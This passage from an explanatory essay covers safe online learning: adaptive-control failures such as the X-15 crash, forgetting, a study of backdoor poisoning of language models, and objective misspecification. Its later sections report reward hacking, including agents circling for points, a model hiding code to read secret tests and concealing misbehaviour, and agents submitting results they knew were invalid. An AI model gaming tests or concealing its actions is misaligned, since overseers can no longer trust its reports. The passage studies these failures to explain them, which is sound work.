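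In both proofs, the set of plausible models only shrinks, because each episode rules some out and none returns. That works for a fixed world that the system does not yet know. If somebody waxes the track after 50 drives, the true model may be one that the program has already ruled out, and the guarantee no longer applies. The methods can handle a change from before learning started, provided the initial set allowed for it. Wendl and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks where the cautious policy had trained with different physics, and SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five.

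Engineers can avoid safety violations during learning by training only in a simulator. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained in simulation that ran on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone without further training. But a simulator is also a world model. A robot can practise braking on simulated waxed floors only if the designers included them, and it can't discover a barrier that was installed after the simulator was built.

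### Asking a person

A person who works in the building may know about the stairwell and the badge. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied when an agent can rely on such a mentor without asking about everything. The agent's score at each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, and these chances multiply, like the success rates of steps in a long plan.

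They first show that, in general, an agent whose rate of questions falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. They also show that asking works if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent's rate of questions and its extra risk compared with the mentor then both fall towards zero.

For this to work, the mentor's answers must remain useful in similar situations. Suppose the mentor chose an action in an earlier situation x′, and the agent repeats it in the current situation x. The chance of avoiding catastrophe must then be at most L‖x − x′‖ lower than if the mentor had chosen the action in x. With L = 0.01 and a distance of 2, the difference is at most two percentage points. The agent acts by itself when it has a close enough precedent and otherwise asks the mentor.

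Plaut and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to agents that also have to earn reward in a world with irreversible actions. The agent's average loss per step, compared with the mentor, tends to zero, but slowly if a situation takes many numbers to describe. With n numbers, the bound on the total loss over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 for n = 1 and about 530,000 for n = 10. Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to its mentor and requests it more often when it expects to learn more from it. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often.

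These proofs assume that the mentor answers in time. Waymo's cars waited at dark traffic lights because too many of them asked for help at the same time, and ispace's lander had nobody to ask during its descent. The agent must also recognise that a situation is unfamiliar. If the robot describes D3 only as a door in room 1, it will find D3 similar to D1, which the mentor has already told it to go through, so it will not ask.

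## Can a model that changes in use be trusted?

Even if a robot could explore without breaking anything, there would be a second objection to online learning. Harmless data can still produce a wrong update, and after any update the robot is no longer the system that its engineers tested. If it completes 299 errands without a failure and then changes its model, those errands are evidence about the old model.

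Control engineers faced this problem long before anyone retrained a neural network on a robot. They developed adaptive control, in which controllers adjust their own settings while they run. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace much of the early interest to autopilots in the 1950s. Fast aircraft flew in such varied conditions that no single group of settings worked for all of them. An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, measured the error between what the aircraft did and what it should have done, then moved each setting in the direction that reduced the error. This is gradient descent, which AdaJEPA also uses to update its world model. Engineers soon found that the rule could make a system unstable, especially if there was a delay between measuring the error and changing the settings.

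### When the data can't identify the fault

Suppose a robot has one motor on its front axle and another on its rear axle. Its model predicts its speed as θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the commands to the front and rear motors and θ₁ and θ₂ are the motors' strengths. Both strengths start at 0.5, but then the rear motor wears and its true strength falls to 0.3.

The robot always sends both motors the same command u. It expects a speed of u and gets 0.8u. Because the commands are identical, gradient descent lowers the model's estimates of both motors' strengths equally, from 0.5 to 0.4. The model now predicts the speed correctly, but both estimates are wrong, including the front motor's, which was right before the update. If the rear motor later cuts out, the robot will move at 0.5u when its model predicts 0.4u.

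The two inputs always move together, so the robot can learn only the sum of their effects. To learn each strength separately, it needs what control engineers call persistent excitation. Write φ for the vector of inputs, here (u₁, u₂). The inputs are persistently exciting if there are a length of time T and a number α > 0 such that, in every period of length T and for every direction v of length 1,

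∫ (v · φ)² dt ≥ α.

Every combination of the inputs has to keep varying or stay away from zero. The robot fails this condition in the direction v = (1, −1)/√2, because the difference between its commands is always zero. The condition has to hold in every period because the motors may wear again.

The robot could meet the condition by sometimes sending the motors different commands, but then it would drive less smoothly. As Annaswamy and Fradkov recount, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum argued in 1960 that a controller of an uncertain system has to both probe the system and act cautiously, and that too much of either interferes with the other.

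Deliberate probing can work well. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes test flights from Learn-to-Fly, a NASA project in which uncrewed aircraft used programmed test movements to help relearn their dynamics in the air. On one flight, the engineers used the flaps to cancel the aircraft's natural stability in roll. The aircraft rolled from side to side at first, but the oscillations died down for a time as the controller received more accurate models. A pilot who flew the destabilised aircraft by remote control found it difficult to handle.

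### The Rohrs counterexample

By about 1980, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers would keep an unknown machine stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the structure of the machine's equations but not the numbers in them. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined what happens when the assumed structure is slightly wrong, as it is for every physical machine.

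In their example, the designer believes that the machine's output y responds to a command u according to

dy/dt = −y + 2u.

The designer's equation leaves out a second lag in the real machine. This lag fades about 15 times as fast as the response in the equation. The controller feeds the measured output back into the command and adjusts the strength of this feedback to make the machine follow a reference model. Any amount of corrective feedback is safe in the designer's equation, but with the extra lag, the system becomes unstable once the feedback strength exceeds about 17. The strength starts at 0.65, which seems to leave plenty of room.

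Rohrs and colleagues gave the controller a constant target of 2 and added a small oscillation, 0.5 sin 8t, to the measured output. In the simulation, the output seemed to settle with a small, steady error, but the feedback strength kept drifting until the system became unstable.

The drift comes from the update rule, which changes each setting in proportion to the tracking error multiplied by a measured signal. The disturbance appears in both, so their product contains its square. A sine wave averages zero over a cycle, but its square averages one half, so its effect on the setting does not cancel out. The drift grows with the square of the disturbance, so halving the disturbance slows the drift to about a quarter of its speed. Rohrs and colleagues conclude that a disturbance of any size will eventually make the system unstable if it lasts long enough. A constant measurement error also made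 the system unstable, after the output had looked settled for a long time.

The same disturbance would not have destabilised a controller with its feedback fixed at 0.65. The adaptive controller received no false or unusual data. Its error looked acceptable until shortly before it failed, so an engineer watching only the output would have had no warning until then.

The paper's claim that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence started a long debate. When Rohrs and colleagues (1985) published the work in a journal, the editor added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström because of the debate already under way.

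### How control engineers responded

Annaswamy and Fradkov sort the replies into two groups. Some researchers kept the old update rules but required persistently exciting commands, while others changed the rules.

One change is a dead zone, which stops all updates while the error is smaller than a threshold. HYDRA's threshold for starting a repair works in much the same way. If the dead zone's threshold is larger than any error the disturbance can cause, the drift never starts. But the designer has to know how large the disturbance can be, and the controller doesn't adapt to real changes that cause only small errors.

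Another safeguard is to limit how far the settings can move. In the Rohrs example, a cap of 10 on the feedback strength would stop the drift well short of 17. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues showed in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that such limits make linear systems robust to unmodelled dynamics when the controller can measure their full state. But to choose the cap, an engineer needs to know roughly where the danger begins, which depends on the dynamics the model omits.

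A third type of rule adds a constant pull towards a starting value, so that the setting θ changes at the rate

−γeφ − σ(θ − θ₀),

where e is the error, γ sets the speed of learning and σ the strength of the pull towards θ₀. Small pushes from a disturbance then can't accumulate forever. But the pull also acts when θ is correct and θ₀ isn't, so the controller settles for a slightly wrong value. Machine learning uses the same idea under the name regularisation.

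These repairs did not settle how much model error an adaptive controller can tolerate. Engineers routinely calculate this amount, called the stability margin, for fixed controllers. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, a later MIT thesis, describes finding useful margins for adaptive systems as a problem that had remained open since the early 1980s, and solves it for one class of linear systems.

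### The X-15 crash

An adaptive controller had contributed to a pilot's death long before Rohrs and his colleagues wrote their paper. The X-15 was a rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968 and reached more than six times the speed of sound. Only the third of the three built had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which set its own gains. A gain is how strongly a controller corrects an error. A high gain makes the aircraft follow the pilot's commands closely, but if the gain is too high, the aircraft oscillates.

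In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain how the MH-96 was designed to stay just below that point. It filtered its own commands to pick out oscillations of about half a cycle per second, the frequency at which its designers expected trouble. If the oscillations exceeded a set level, it lowered the gain; otherwise, it raised the gain. Pilots generally rated the aircraft with the MH-96 at least as highly as the two with fixed gains.

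On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the third X-15 up for its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the sequence of events. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a scientific experiment in the wingtip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights, but ground controllers kept telling him that the flight looked good. The aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of travel, and at 10:34:01 Adams reported that he was in a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin 29 seconds later, upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

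Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that the adaptive controller's oscillations produced the forces that destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams was supposed to switch it off when he changed to manual control, and apparently forgot. Barshi and colleagues also conclude that he could very probably have recovered if ground control had ended the mission when the first faults appeared.

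Dydek and colleagues tested in simulation whether a modern adaptive controller would have done better. They represented the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right control surface. With a reconstructed MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spinning dive, much as the real one had. It recovered and completed the manoeuvre when they used their new controller. They write that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

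That claim goes well beyond the evidence. They chose the 80 per cent figure and designed the new controller to cope with lost control effectiveness. The simulation also failed to reproduce some events, such as the recovery from the spin. The simulation is better evidence that theory had improved since 1967 than that an adaptive controller would have saved this flight.

NASA (2015) reviewed the accident and found that an old pencil-and-paper technique, describing-function analysis, predicts the MH-96's oscillation. Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, thinks designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the oscillation. The MH-96 had a few gains and a simple rule for changing them. A neural world model has far more adjustable numbers, and no comparable technique exists for predicting how they will behave as they change.

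*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that this was the only aerospace accident that had killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That could mean that such systems are safe, or that few crewed vehicles have used them.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Accurate data can also damage a neural network. The one-weight model of the robot on the carpet learned to predict 0.8 metres per command. When the robot returns to a bare floor, its prediction is wrong again, because the update overwrote the old value of 1. A larger network could store both values and use the camera to choose between them. But if it trains only on carpet, the new data does nothing to preserve its predictions for bare floors. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. *Why Do Neural Networks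 Forget* (2026) explains that the gradient update for a new task can increase the error on an old one, and that forgetting gets worse as the number of tasks grows and the tasks differ more from one another.

Engineers can reduce forgetting by storing old examples and mixing them into the new training data. But if the world has changed, some of the old examples are wrong, such as recordings of trips through D1 from before the barrier went up.

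Long training can also cause loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes unable to acquire new knowledge. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) distinguishes this from forgetting, which is the loss of old knowledge. Plasticity can be lost when early tasks push the weights into a region that gradient descent does not easily leave.

Dohare and colleagues made the problem widely known with a 2024 study in *Nature*, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained networks on a long series of image tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot while repeatedly changing the friction of the ground, and the standard learning method got worse at adapting. Their remedy was to keep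 resetting a small share of the least-used units in the network.

Those networks were small, and researchers have since tested whether size protects against the problem. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that represents words. The models learned from eight languages in turn, five billion tokens (word fragments) at a time, for up to 48 rounds. After each round, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded it.

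All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first round, and the model with 83 million parameters after the seventh. Practice with other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster, though the gain was only a little over 1.5 per cent for the largest. Larger models declined later, but doubling a model's size would less than double the time before it declined. The decline also occurred when the mixture of languages stayed constant throughout training, which suggests that abrupt changes are not needed to cause it.

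Networks lose their ability to learn sooner when their tasks change abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks on four benchmarks kept this ability for longer when one task turned gradually into the next. A robot whose wheels wear down slowly may therefore keep learning for longer than one whose building is often rearranged. None of these experiments tested a robot's world model over years of use, so nobody knows how soon such a model would decline. AdaJEPA avoids both this decline and forgetting because it discards its updates after every episode.

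### Data from people who want the update to go wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody tries to mislead the system. A robot that learns from what happens around it can also learn from events that people stage. Suppose the robot learns its preconditions by Stern and Juba's cautious rule, and a prankster lifts the barrier by hand while the robot goes through without a badge. That one recording, which is accurate but leaves out the prankster, removes the badge from the robot's list of preconditions.

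The chatbot Tay is the best-known early case. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and other abusive messages. In *Learning from Tay's introduction*, Microsoft's Peter Lee wrote that the company had tested Tay with many kinds of users but had overlooked this attack. Users could also tell Tay to repeat their words, so it is a less clear example of poisoned learning than people often suggest.

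In later experiments, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) inserted documents into the training data of language models to make the models misbehave whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million parameters and for models with 13 billion, although the larger models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. More clean data therefore doesn't necessarily make an attacker who can insert a fixed number of documents less dangerous.

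Self-updating agents can also get worse without being attacked. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) examines language-model agents that improve themselves, for instance by keeping a memory of past tasks or training on their own output. Some agents refused harmful requests less often after building up memories. Even accurate memories can lead an agent to a bad rule. In one example, a customer-service agent with a record of refunds that earned high ratings began to offer refunds that customers had not requested.

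### What regulators allow

Testing has to keep up with these changes. If the robot updates its model after every errand, each version completes only one of the 299 errands its owner needs to see.

Aviation regulators have mostly dealt with this by excluding models that change in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that finish learning before approval and then stay frozen. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which is fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and starts with learned AI.

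Medical regulation in the United States leaves more room for models that change in use. Under 2024 guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes which changes it intends to make to a device's software, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. The plan can include updates that the device makes automatically.

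The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to the systems it classes as high-risk. A "substantial modification" to such a system requires a new assessment, but changes the system makes by learning in use do not count as one if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The Act also requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later training data.

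The American and European rules both depend on a list of expected changes, much as HYDRA depends on a list of numbers that might need repair. A manufacturer could plan for a worn motor and specify how far the model may adjust, but would struggle to plan for a barrier that nobody expected.

### Freezing and updating

The usual compromise is to learn offline. Robots in the field record what happens, and engineers use the records to train a new version of the model, test it and then release it. They can look for suspicious data before training and rerun old tests to detect forgetting. They can release the new version to a few robots first and go back to the old one if it does badly.

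Keeping every robot on the same version also makes testing faster. A hundred robots that each run 30 errands a day complete 3,000 in a day. If none of those errands fails, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the shared version fails less than once in 1,000 errands. If each robot learns separately, their models differ, and one robot's errands are much weaker evidence about the others.

But offline updates are slow, and they are only as good as their tests. A robot at the barrier stays stuck until the next release, and a spacecraft landing on the Moon can't wait for one. Engineers can also test the wrong things. After Waymo updated its software to handle flooded roads, one of its cars still drove into a flooded street.

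The case for freezing a system between releases is that the version in use is the one that passed the tests. Remote Agent's managers accepted this argument when they again flew software with a known fault because they trusted it more than an untested patch. If something goes wrong, investigators can also examine the same software that made the decision.

A frozen system can also become unsafe, because the world can change after the system is tested. A robot that brakes in time to avoid a stairwell on a dry floor can slide over the edge once the floor is waxed, even though its software hasn't changed. NASA (2015) cites a review of reusable launch vehicles between 1990 and 2002, which found that better guidance, navigation and control might have mitigated over 40 per cent of the failures that began with other malfunctions. Adaptive control is one such technology, but the figure doesn't measure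 how much adaptation would contribute.

For its Space Launch System rocket, NASA combined fixed and adaptive control. A conventional controller with fixed gains steers the rocket, and a simple adaptive part adjusts how strongly the controller responds. The adaptive part increases the response when the rocket strays too far from its course and reduces it when it detects unwanted oscillations. In 2013, engineers tested the software on an F/A-18 jet, which flew more than 100 trajectories that imitated normal and extreme launches.

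Engineers can check such a system in advance because the adaptive part changes so little. If they can show that every permitted gain is safe, they don't need to approve each adjustment during flight. The same approach would work for the strength of the robot's motors, but not for the badge, because there the robot has to add a new fact to its model. It would also fail for a neural network with millions of weights, because nobody can test every combination an update might produce.

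## Why does a better world model not settle what the system should aim at?

Suppose engineers solved all these problems, so that a robot could correct its world model quickly and safely, with updates they could always trust. Its plans would then have exactly the results it predicted. The owner might still object to those results, because better predictions do not improve the robot's objective.

Suppose that, in the errand with the box, door D1 is locked and its key hangs on a hook in room 1. The robot's model includes only one way to open a locked door, so its plan has eight steps: the original five, plus going to the key, taking it, and unlocking and opening the door. One day the robot misjudges its speed, hits D1 and bursts it open. Its model had predicted that the door would stay shut, so the robot accurately corrects the model by adding ramming as an action, with the broken door among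 the effects. Once the owner has repaired the door, the robot can plan the same errand in six steps by ramming D1 instead of fetching the key.

Suppose the robot's objective gives 100 points for the box and subtracts 1 for each step. The owner agrees with both but would also subtract 50 for a broken door.

| Plan | Steps | Value under the robot's objective | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
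| Fetch the key | 8 | 92 | 92 |
| Ram the door | 6 | 94 | 44 |

With the old model, the robot fetched the key only because it didn't know it could get through the door by damaging it. The better model leads it to damage the door, which gains the robot 2 points but leaves the owner 48 points worse off.

The robot's monitor can detect the first, accidental collision but not the deliberate ones, because the updated model predicts them. Improving the model would prevent model exploitation, but here it led to the damage.

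Now imagine a second owner with an identical building, who is about to have D1 torn out and does not care what happens to it. The robot could make exactly the same observations in both buildings, yet ramming is wrong in one and harmless in the other. Let R* stand for what the owner really wants. If nobody else acts, the probability of a record of states and actions is

π(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …,

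where π is the robot's policy and P describes how the world responds. The policy depends on the objective that the designer wrote, and R* appears nowhere in the product. The record is therefore equally probable whichever owner the robot has. By Bayes' rule, it cannot change the odds between them, provided the robot's initial beliefs about the owner's wishes did not depend on its beliefs about how the world works. More data of the same kind makes P more accurate and leaves those odds where they were.

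### Facts that the goal does not name

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), uses the standard definition of a goal as a set of facts G that the final state must contain, and *Goal Alignment* (2023) calls such a G a partial goal specification. A goal defined this way permits every side effect it does not name. If a plan ends in a state s that contains G, and x is any fact outside G, then s ∪ {x} and s \ {x} also contain G, so the truth of x does not affect whether the plan is correct. With 20 facts, one of them in the goal, there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 goal states, and "D1 is intact" is false in half of them. Similarly, a reward function that leaves out the door's condition gives the same reward whether the door is intact or broken. If ramming the door saves a step, a planner that minimises steps will ram it.

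An obvious remedy is to penalise side effects, but this can favour the wrong plan. Klassen and colleagues count a fact as a side effect if the plan changes its truth value and the goal did not ask for that, and they look for plans with the fewest side effects. Both ways of fetching the box leave D1 open and unlocked. Ramming the door changes one more fact, because D1 is no longer intact. Using the key changes two more, because the key is no longer on its hook and the robot is now holding it. The planner therefore rams the door unless the robot has actions for locking it and hanging up the key, which the planner can add to the plan that uses the key.

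Klassen and colleagues therefore also tried counting the goals that a plan stops others from reaching. In their test world, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil that a beaver and a raccoon cannot cross. The direct route blocks all three of the animals' possible goals, while a plan that cleans a few squares on the way blocks only one. But the researchers had written both the oil and the list of possible goals into the problem by hand.

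An older proposal also relies on a list. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) imagines a program that deletes irreplaceable files to bring a computer's disk use below 90 per cent. It proposes two kinds of standing instruction. A "dont-disturb" constraint, such as never deleting a file that isn't backed up, overrides any goal. A "restore" constraint, such as compressing files again after use, gives way to the goal if the two conflict. If "D1 is intact" were a dont-disturb constraint, the robot would fetch the key, or refuse the errand if there were no key. The designer has to write this constraint only once for all errands, but still has to anticipate that doors need protecting.

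Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) argue in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that learned world models may make incomplete goals more common. When one person writes both the model and the goal, the model tends to contain little beyond what the task needs, and writing it forces that person to think about the surroundings. Someone who sets a goal for a learned model may not know which facts it contains or exactly what they refer to. But a planner can only protect what its model represents, and a learned model may include details, such as the condition of doors, that a hand-written one would leave out. So a planner may need a richer model to avoid a side effect, but somebody or something still has to identify that effect as bad.

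### How much an omission can cost

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when the loss from an incomplete objective has no limit, unlike the fixed loss from a broken door. In its model, L numbers describe the state of the world, s, and a person's welfare U rises with each of them. Resources are limited by the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every number. The robot's objective rises with only J of the numbers, where J is less than L, and the robot keeps improving its score towards the highest that the resources allow. Each number i has a minimum value bᵢ.

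Pick any level of welfare u, however low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot eventually drives welfare down to u or below if two conditions hold:

- For every level of welfare, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Going far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or worse.
- At least one omitted number has a low enough floor. How low depends on u and on the objective.

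The proof starts from the highest-scoring state among the feasible states with welfare of at least u, which exists by compactness. From there, the robot can lower a number that the objective omits, which leaves the score unchanged, and spend the freed resources on a number that the objective counts. The new state is feasible and scores higher, so its welfare must be below u. Since it outscores every feasible state with welfare of at least u, a robot that keeps improving its score will end up with welfare below u. No step of the proof involves a wrong prediction, and a better world model could get the robot there sooner.

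An invented example shows the effect of the first condition. Let x be the speed of the robot's deliveries and y the condition of the building, with x + y ≤ 0. The robot's objective counts only x, so the robot keeps raising x and letting y fall. One owner's welfare is 2 − e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, so each further gain matters less and each further loss matters more. Another owner's welfare is x + y.

| Speed x | Condition y | First owner's welfare | Second owner's welfare |
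|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −18.1 | 0 |
| 5 | −5 | −146.4 | 0 |

The first owner benefits at first, then loses without limit as long as y can keep falling. The second will always trade condition for speed at the same rate, so the set of acceptable states is unbounded, the first condition fails and no harm follows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and then fall in a simulated recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two they put in the objective, overall welfare ended lower than it started.

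The second condition matters more in practice than the phrase "without limit" suggests. If y cannot fall below −1, the first owner never does worse than −1.1. A real building has a finite number of doors, so the theorem describes what happens as the lower limit falls and does not predict infinite damage from a particular robot. The theorem also needs an objective for which more is always better, such as boxes per hour. A robot whose goal is one box in room 1 can stop when the box arrives. Finally, the theorem assumes that C rises with every number, so lowering an omitted number always frees something the robot can use. That assumption is false when a vase stands in a corner and the robot gains nothing by breaking it, so the vase is probably safe.

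Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two remedies. In the first, the robot holds constant every number that the objective omits. A higher score then always means higher welfare, provided the objective values the remaining numbers as the person does. But the robot has to keep track of things that nobody listed. In the second, the person revises the objective at regular intervals. This is guaranteed to help only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts.

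### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in contracts. A complete contract would state what a worker should do and receive in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and a court could not verify some of the terms they would like. Designers of reward functions also lack foresight and time, and current methods cannot reward some of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrongly specified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*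 (2025) extends the comparison to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to assign each one a correct reward.

Adding easily measured terms can make a contract worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a strong reward for a measurable task draws effort away from tasks that nobody can measure. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. For the same reason, a designer who cannot reward care for the building might get better results by rewarding speed less.

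Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks around it. Law and custom supply what lawyers call implied terms, and the worker expects to be blamed or billed for breaking the vase. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not think designers can simply write them in, because the terms vary with the situation. For example, if the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, people may not care about the vase.

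Language models are trained on text about vases, and one could presumably predict that the owner would object. They are therefore a good test of whether a system that can predict what people want will also do it.

### Getting the score without doing the task

Researchers use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but not as its designer intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case in the video game CoastRunners. The company's researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent to get a high score, assuming this would mean finishing a boat race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit three targets each time they reappeared, and its timing shows that it had learned how they worked. It caught fire, crashed into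 other boats and did not finish the race, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, explains that points meant to help an agent learn had changed which behaviour scored best.

Recent language-model agents do similar things on harder tasks. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

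The result depended on how METR treated these attempts. When METR counted them as failures, its usual rule, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. When it left them out, too few long tasks remained, and the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It thinks other evidence suggests that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, and it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

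Unlike the boat agent, GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions that ruled out some of what it did, but the program that scored its work did not fully match those instructions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives more direct evidence that ignorance is not the cause. It planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents gamed the score in 57.1 per cent of runs. The agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid, and prompts about validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Because the shortcuts were planted to tempt the agents, the rate in ordinary work could be much lower.

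Training for reward may make models more likely to exploit loopholes. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found exploits in 0.6 per cent of cases for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model with further reinforcement learning. That is only one pair of models, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such rates across studies, since they depend on the tasks and on the opportunities to cheat. Thaman also found that closing known loopholes through simple changes to the test environment removed 87.7 per cent of exploits without reducing success at the tasks. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

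### What feedback has to contain

One objection is that people's reactions often correct objectives. The owner comes home, finds D1 broken and shouts at the robot, which can observe the shouting like any other event. OpenAI thought a very small amount of feedback on the boat's behaviour might have stopped it from circling.

This objection is right, and it narrows the argument. The product of probabilities above left out R* because nobody in the record acted on their wishes, but a shout does depend on those wishes. If the first owner would shout at a broken door with probability 0.9, and the owner who plans to tear the door out would do so with probability 0.05, one shout multiplies the odds in favour of the first owner by 18. Even a building full of carefully repaired doors is evidence that someone wants them intact. Observations can therefore show that an objective is wrong when they include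 behaviour that depends on what people want.

The robot also needs a rule that connects the owner's behaviour with what the owner wants. Without one, it will learn that ramming D1 causes shouting and record that as an effect of the action. Its predictions improve again, but it keeps ramming the door because its goal has no condition about shouting. Adding "nobody is shouting" to the goal would be a poor fix, since the robot could ram the door while the owner is out. The designer has to make the robot treat the shout as evidence about its objective, which requires an assumption about how people express what they want.

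A model-based learner estimates the reward function R from experience, but the rewards it observes come from the objective as written, so they can't show that the objective is wrong. Every lap of the lagoon gave the boat agent accurate data about R, and even a perfect estimate would have confirmed that circling scored best. Exposing the mistake requires a signal from outside the scoring rule, for instance from a person who watches the race and says that this is not what they meant.

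The person giving feedback must be able to see what happened. Someone who checked only whether the tests passed would approve an answer copied from hidden source code, and their feedback would then reinforce the cheating. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had also concealed misbehaviour.

Feedback after the event comes too late to save the door, but a robot whose world model predicts the damage can show it to the owner before acting. Klassen and colleagues suggest execution monitors that, unlike Shakey's, track possible side effects as well as progress towards the goal. They also point to earlier work in which a planner offers several different plans and the user picks one. The owner could then reject the six-step plan and choose one that is two steps longer. But a plan in a detailed model may change hundreds of facts, and the owner has time to look at only a few of them.

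## What happens to a goal when the model it is written in changes?

An owner who does not want D1 broken can add "D1 is intact" to the robot's goal. This is easy with a hand-written domain model, which includes "D1 is intact" as a named fact. A neural world model has no such fact. It describes a whole scene with a few hundred numbers, none of them labelled "door" or "box". Relearning the model from data may improve the robot's predictions, but it may also make a wrong objective harder to correct, because the designer may no longer have the terms needed to state the goal.

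The words of a goal can also stop matching the model while the robot is in use. Suppose the building's managers replace the wall between room 1 and room 2 with a folding partition. A model that keeps learning may predict the robot's movements best by dividing the floor into three zones, one of which extends across the partition. The goal "the box is in room 1" then matches no combination of zones, although the owner still knows where she wants the box.

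### Ontological crises

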